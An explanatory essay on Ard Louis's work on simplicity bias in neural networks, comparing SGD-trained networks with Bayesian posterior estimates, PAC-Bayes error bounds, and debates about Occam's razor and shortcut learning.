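In the group's main test, a network learned to tell odd numbers from even ones in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 nodes. Mingard and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images from a million random starts, stopping each time when it made no errors on the training images. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images. A "function" is one set of 100 answers, so about 10³⁰ functions fit the training data. For comparison, they drew a million samples from an estimate of the Bayesian posterior. Louis showed the first results in Oxford a week after getting them.

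The two methods had 913 functions in common, which carried 97.70 percent of SGD's probability and 99.96 percent of the estimated posterior's. A few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability under either method, and the two probabilities for these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. This is close agreement, given that the average function that fits the data has a posterior probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

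Networks trained with SGD misclassified 1.88 percent of the test images on average, slightly more than the 1.61 percent for the posterior samples. If SGD were the main source of good generalisation, its networks should have done much better than the samples.

The 913 shared functions still support Louis, but they are a less detailed match between SGD and the posterior than the number might suggest. The group also found that a function's probability is roughly the product of separate probabilities for each image, and that a network is much more likely to misread some images than others. Ten ambiguous digits are enough to generate 1,024 different functions. So the agreement largely means that the same digits are hard to classify under both SGD and the posterior, and about equally hard. A much larger test is out of reach because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of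 samples needed.

The match became much worse when the group replaced 20 percent of the training labels with random ones:

| | Correct labels | 20% randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 100 | 50 |
| Shared functions' part of the optimiser's probability | 97.70% | 24.3% |
| Shared functions' part of the estimated posterior | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| Mean error after training | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Mean error of the posterior samples | 1.61% | 5.80% |

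With the randomised labels, training still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but about three quarters of the runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. The gap in mean error does not depend on which functions recurred, so chance in sampling cannot explain it. Mingard and colleagues explain that noisy labels make the posterior less biased, so the regions no longer differ enough in size to determine where training ends. This fits the landscape picture, but it also limits the claim, since real data often contain wrong labels, and here training more than doubled the error.

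The group repeated the comparison with clothing photographs, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD, and found good correlations throughout. In one test they added max-pooling, a standard addition to image networks. This made the best function more likely both in the posterior, which is estimated without training, and after training, where the mean error fell from 2.25 to 1.96 percent.

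Training details still made a difference. With one variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the error on MNIST from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. Such differences matter more for tuning a network than for answering Louis's question.

### What the posterior estimate assumes

Random parameters would almost never fit 10,000 images, so nobody can sample the true posterior for this network directly, and the group used a Gaussian process instead. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs for any fixed set of images approach a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The network's design determines how strongly the outputs for any two images are correlated. One can then use standard formulas to condition this distribution on the training labels and sample predictions for the test images.

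The method assumes that 1,024 nodes are close enough to infinitely many. The group had checked this approximation for untrained networks by comparing it with 10⁷ random draws on a few images, which is easier than checking it after conditioning on 10,000 labels. The method also treats "odd" and "even" as the numbers 1 and −1 and rounds the outputs to a decision only at the end. With the loss function practitioners usually prefer for classification, the estimate needs a further approximation, and the match was looser.

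A more basic limitation is that the hidden layers of an infinitely wide network of this kind do not adapt to the data. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian processes lack this feature learning. The experiment therefore compares trained finite networks with an idealised infinite one, whose posterior could differ from that of the finite network. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues approximated finite Bayesian networks by another method and found larger differences from SGD than the Gaussian-process studies had.

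Still, the estimate, which involves no training, overlapped more with SGD than the neural tangent kernel did. The kernel is a theory of gradient descent itself, for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, but on the same MNIST task the functions found with it accounted for only 65.8 percent of SGD's probability.

### Does training add a bias of its own?

Louis concluded on his last Lisbon slide that SGD "is not the source of the good generalization performance". Two years later, Mingard and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their results do not rule out useful biases from SGD. The later wording suits the evidence better, because a close match on a few fairly easy tasks shows that training need not add much but leaves open whether it sometimes does.

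Other researchers have tested the idea without Gaussian processes, by drawing random parameters until a network fits the training data. This is feasible only with very few training examples. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, found that networks chosen this way generalised about as well as trained ones. But Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that wider networks generalised better only when trained with SGD, not when selected by random draws, so the benefit of width came from training. Extra depth made generalisation worse in both cases, which suggests that the architecture was the cause.

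In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Yotam Alexander and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. They proved that random selection generalises worse as the model gets wider, and that it can do worse than gradient descent. It generalises better as the model gets deeper. The result about width matters for Louis because his group's estimate takes width to infinity. This did no visible harm on MNIST, but the theorem shows that a good match there doesn't guarantee one on other tasks.

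## When a preference for simplicity helps, and what he leaves open

A bias towards simple functions helps only when the target function is also simple, even if training follows the prior closely. Louis usually demonstrates this with the hospital table of seven questions and 128 rows.

### Simple and complex targets

A network with two hidden layers of 40 nodes trains on 64 of the 128 rows until it gets them all right, and then predicts the other 64. For comparison, an unbiased learner picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the same 64 training rows. In the version Louis showed in Lisbon, both learners ran 500 times on each target, with new training rows each time.

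Louis compared two targets with Lempel-Ziv (LZ) scores of 38.5 and 164.5. The score is seven times the number of new phrases the compression method finds in the string of 128 decisions, averaged over reading it forwards and backwards, so the simple target has 5.5 phrases and the complex one has 23.5. On the simple target, the network clearly beat the unbiased learner, which got about half the unseen rows wrong. Networks are "not magic", as he put it in the University of Oxford lecture, and on the complex target the network lost most of its advantage.

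By the rough calculation for a 30-bit target in the previous section, a target stands out from the functions that fit by luck only while its description is well below 64 bits, one bit for each training row. Beyond that, the lucky fits swamp it. (LZ scores are not literal bit counts, so the cut-off does not translate directly into a score.)

The choice of targets favours the network. The group found them by drawing random parameters for the same network, so every target was a function that it produces fairly readily. Even the most complex targets were probably not fully random. The contrast between simple and complex targets still holds, but the size of the network's lead on any one target might be different for targets from another source.

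### Weakening the bias on purpose

A trained network differs from a random guesser in many ways besides its bias. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the earlier work, where researchers could not change the bias much and so could not rule out another property of the network as the cause. In Lisbon, Louis posed the problem as "Can we break the simplicity bias?"

His group's answer uses networks whose nodes apply tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. If the starting weights are widely spread, most nodes have outputs close to −1 or 1, and a small change in the input can flip them from one to the other. After many layers, the network can make unrelated decisions about two patients who differ in a single answer. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. With a narrower spread, similar inputs stay similar.

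In the 2025 paper, Louis and his co-authors compared networks of ten hidden layers whose starting weights had a spread of either 1 or 8. They trained each to zero error on 64 rows, from 1,000 random starts. On simple targets, the networks with the wider spread made significantly more errors and tended to learn functions more complex than the target, while the others usually learned simpler ones than the target. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

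The chaotic networks still strongly favour simple functions, so "break" is too strong a word. But a slightly weaker bias is enough to bring overfitting back, because it no longer offsets the greater number of complex functions. For example, if P(f) falls as 2^(−0.9K) instead of 2^(−K), the total probability at each complexity level K grows as 2^(0.1K), so a level 100 bits higher is about a thousand times more likely.

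The group also capped complexity by throwing away every learned function more complex than a chosen limit. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. As the limit rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew steadily, as classical theory predicts for a learner with more capacity. But the error of the network with the narrow spread hardly changed. So access to complex functions does little harm to a learner that rarely picks them, which answers the worry about too many parameters.

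Wide starting weights could still hurt for another reason, such as making training less stable. The paper's best evidence against this is a prediction that involves no training. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For m = 64, that is about one in 850 if the function is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, and one in 18 billion billion if it is wrong on half. For each level of complexity, the group averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions it had found and multiplied the result by P(K), the prior probability of that level. For both spreads of starting weights, the product matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks reached. Instability in training is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

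On handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), more widely spread starting weights and more layers also increased the error. When the group gave some of the digits wrong labels, which makes the target more complex, the gap between the two kinds of network narrowed. The group could weaken the bias but could not make it much stronger than normal. It expects that too strong a bias would also hurt performance, by preventing networks from learning complex targets.

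In Nature Communications' *Peer Review File*, one referee called a ten-layer network with seven yes-or-no inputs "extremely unrealistic". The group replied that the Ising model is also far simpler than a real magnet, and it added a network with 128 yes-or-no inputs that behaved similarly. This is a good defence of the small model for studying overfitting, but it cannot show that nothing new happens in much larger systems. Another referee asked whether existing theories of very wide networks had already solved the problem. The group answered that those theories can be used to calculate how well a network's bias must align with the data, but don't explain why the two so often align.

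### An error bound from the prior

Louis also turns the argument into a limit on the error. Let P(S) be the total prior probability of the functions that fit the m training examples, which is the chance that a network with random parameters gets every example right. Under a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the error on new examples is, with high probability, at most roughly −ln P(S)/m. More exactly, the share of correct answers is at least P(S)^(1/m), apart from some terms that become negligible for large m. For the unbiased learner with 64 rows, P(S) is 2^(−64), so the bound guarantees only that half the answers are correct, which is no better than guessing by coin toss. If the prior gives the target a probability of 2^(−30), P(S) is at least that large, and the limit on the error falls to about 28 percent. The omitted terms would raise this figure noticeably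 for 64 examples but hardly at all for 10,000.

The bound needs no test data, and Louis showed in Lisbon that it follows the behaviour of real networks quite well. With 10,000 training images, it rose with the share of wrong labels much as the true error did. It also fell at about the right rate as the training set grew, and ranked different network designs reasonably well. The proof covers only a learner that samples from the Bayesian posterior, so applying the bound to ordinary training relies on the close match between that training and Bayesian sampling.

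The formula contains no measure of complexity, so any prior that suits the data gives a low bound, whether or not it favours simple functions. The bound's success is therefore better evidence that the prior matters than that the prior suits the data because it favours simplicity.

### Why should real data be simple?

The explanation depends on real tasks having simple targets. Louis's example is MNIST, in which each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels and so a point in a space of 784 dimensions. In the University of Oxford lecture he said that the images occupy only about 14 or 15 of those dimensions. This number can be estimated from how quickly the gaps between neighbouring images shrink as more images are added. Halving the typical gap takes about 33,000 times as many images in 15 dimensions, and would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many in 784.

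Louis concluded that the images are simple and that a bias towards simplicity suits them. The first claim is reasonable, but the second does not follow from it. Assigning the labels at random makes the target as complex as it can be, but the images still have the same 15 dimensions. The simplicity that matters is that of the relation between images and labels, which the dimension of the images does not measure.

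Louis told the audience that it was "a wide open question" about the nature of the universe why the things people study should be simple. In his later commentary for the University of Oxford, he described a network a colleague had shown him that greatly sped up calculations of fluid flow. Countless other functions would have fitted its training data but broken the laws of fluid motion. Louis took such successes to suggest that the networks' bias mirrors something deep about the natural world.

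This idea is attractive but risks being circular. If simple data explain why networks succeed, the networks' success cannot also be the main evidence that the data are simple. Researchers also tend to publish the problems on which networks work. A better test would independently estimate the complexity of scientific problems, including ones on which networks fail.

### What justifies the razor

Louis covered the history and philosophy of Occam's razor on one slide in Lisbon, where he warned that "the rabbit hole is deep". William of Ockham wrote that plurality should not be posited without necessity. The more familiar version, about not multiplying entities, comes from John Punch's 1639 commentary on Duns Scotus.

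The slide lists two modern defences. One is Bayesian, for which Louis cites David MacKay's textbook. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it gives less to each. If a simple model allows ten equally likely outcomes and a flexible one allows a thousand, any outcome they share is 100 times as likely under the simple model, and so favours it. The other defence comes from Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter, who weigh hypotheses by program length. Next to it, Louis cites a critique by Tom Sterkenburg. He adds that philosophers from Aristotle to Elliott Sober disagree, and he does not take a side.

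Louis's account of neural networks doesn't depend on a general justification of Occam's razor. Experiments can show whether networks favour simple functions without settling whether anyone ought to reason that way. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a preference for simplicity gains nothing on average over all possible targets. Any defence of the razor as a guide to truth therefore needs some assumption about which targets the world contains, which leads back to the simplicity of data.

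### Two questions about generalisation

Louis separates why overparameterised networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others. In Lisbon he attributed the first to the bias of the parameter-function map and left the second to engineers. In his commentary for the University of Oxford, he says that simplicity is too broad to explain the differences between designs. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small detector at every position in an image, so they can recognise a cat in one corner as easily as in another. This builds in a symmetry of the data that a general preference for short descriptions would not single out.

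The distinction is useful, but it leaves a large question to engineers. According to his Oxford lecture, the error in the ImageNet contest had fallen to about 2 percent by 2020. All the improvement from AlexNet onwards was among networks that already generalised, so under his distinction it belongs to the engineers' question.

His group now looks to feature learning for much of the answer. The last hidden layer of a network turns each image into a set of numbers, called features, and the output is a weighted sum of them. Feature learning is the change in these features during training. The group told Nature Communications that it believes most of the differences between good and better networks come from this process. It also described a separate paper's finding that many networks trained to sort images into C classes reduce the independent patterns in their last layer to C. For the ten digits,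 that would mean ten patterns, however many nodes the layer has. If so, training adds a further simplification to the one already in the prior.

Louis's position on the optimiser's role has changed. In 2021 he concluded that stochastic gradient descent was not the source of good generalisation. In the paper published in January 2025, he and his co-authors wrote that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds. They still hold that the prior explains why networks generalise at all. The title of his Oxford workshop talk that March included both feature learning and inductive bias.

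The paper's main experiments use fully connected networks, in which every node feeds every node of the next layer, on Boolean functions and small images. It does not test language models, and only mentions recent work on compression and possible links with Solomonoff's theory. The case that the prior dominates is therefore much stronger for small classifiers than for language models.

### Hype and the second hospital

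Louis's remarks on hype come mostly from his University of Oxford lecture of February 2020. He read out a 1950s newspaper report that the US Navy expected its new perceptron machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. He also described the two collapses in funding that followed later waves of enthusiasm. A friend had told him that putting "artificial intelligence" in a company's title doubled its valuation. He thought newspaper claims about AI taking jobs and replacing doctors were mostly hype and "probably not true". But he did not expect the current enthusiasm to collapse, because the applications were real, and he ended by saying that machine learning was transforming physics.

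Louis gave specific examples of networks being unreliable. A network trained on scans from one hospital can be very accurate there but much less accurate at another, and "nobody quite knows why". Changing a few pixels can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent put small stickers on a road and made a Tesla swerve out of its lane, which a human driver would not have done. Louis argued that such failures will stay mysterious until researchers understand why networks work at all.

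His theory does help show where the hospital problem arises. It defines generalisation as success on new examples from the same source as the training data, and a second hospital is a different source. The PAC-Bayes bound therefore does not apply there, even if P(S) suggests a low error at the first hospital.

A preference for simplicity may even be part of the cause. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut, a rule that works on held-out data from the same source but fails elsewhere. Suppose the first hospital uses one scanner for its sickest patients. "Ill if the image comes from that scanner" is a simpler rule than any description of a tumour, and it could pass every test at that hospital. The paper's remedy starts with a deliberately small network. If that network can solve the task, the data probably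 contain a shortcut.

This does not contradict Louis, since the shortcut is a simple function that fits the data. But the bias he credits for success at the first hospital could also cause the failure at the second. A referee for Nature Communications pointed out that fixing the first layer of an image network to biologically inspired filters made it more robust to noise and to unfamiliar images. Louis's group took up the suggestion, and the published paper cites that work as a source of other useful biases.

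Louis also connects his research to the complaint that networks are black boxes whose decisions are hard to explain or challenge. His research offers limited help with this, because knowing that a network favours simple functions does not show which function it learned, or why it would send a particular patient to hospital.

### Learning in brains

In January 2026, Louis asked an Oxford audience how the principle extends to neural learning. He opened his 2020 lecture with Alan Turing's proposal to build a program like a child's mind and then educate it. In Turing's terms, Louis attributes generalisation mostly to the child program and less to the education.

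People seem to prefer simple explanations, at least in the laboratory. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, participants saw a cluster of points and chose which of two shapes had produced it. When choosing between a dot and a line on weak evidence, they often chose the dot even though the points lay closer to the line. A dot is the simpler model because it has fewer dimensions.

The result fits the Bayesian defence of the razor better than it fits Louis's theory, because it concerns the flexibility of a model rather than the length of a program. It also doesn't show where the preference comes from, because evolution and experience have both shaped an adult's brain. Louis's prior describes a network before any training, so a closer parallel to his experiments would be to take the wiring of a real neural circuit, give its connections random strengths, and see whether simple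 functions come up more often than complex ones.
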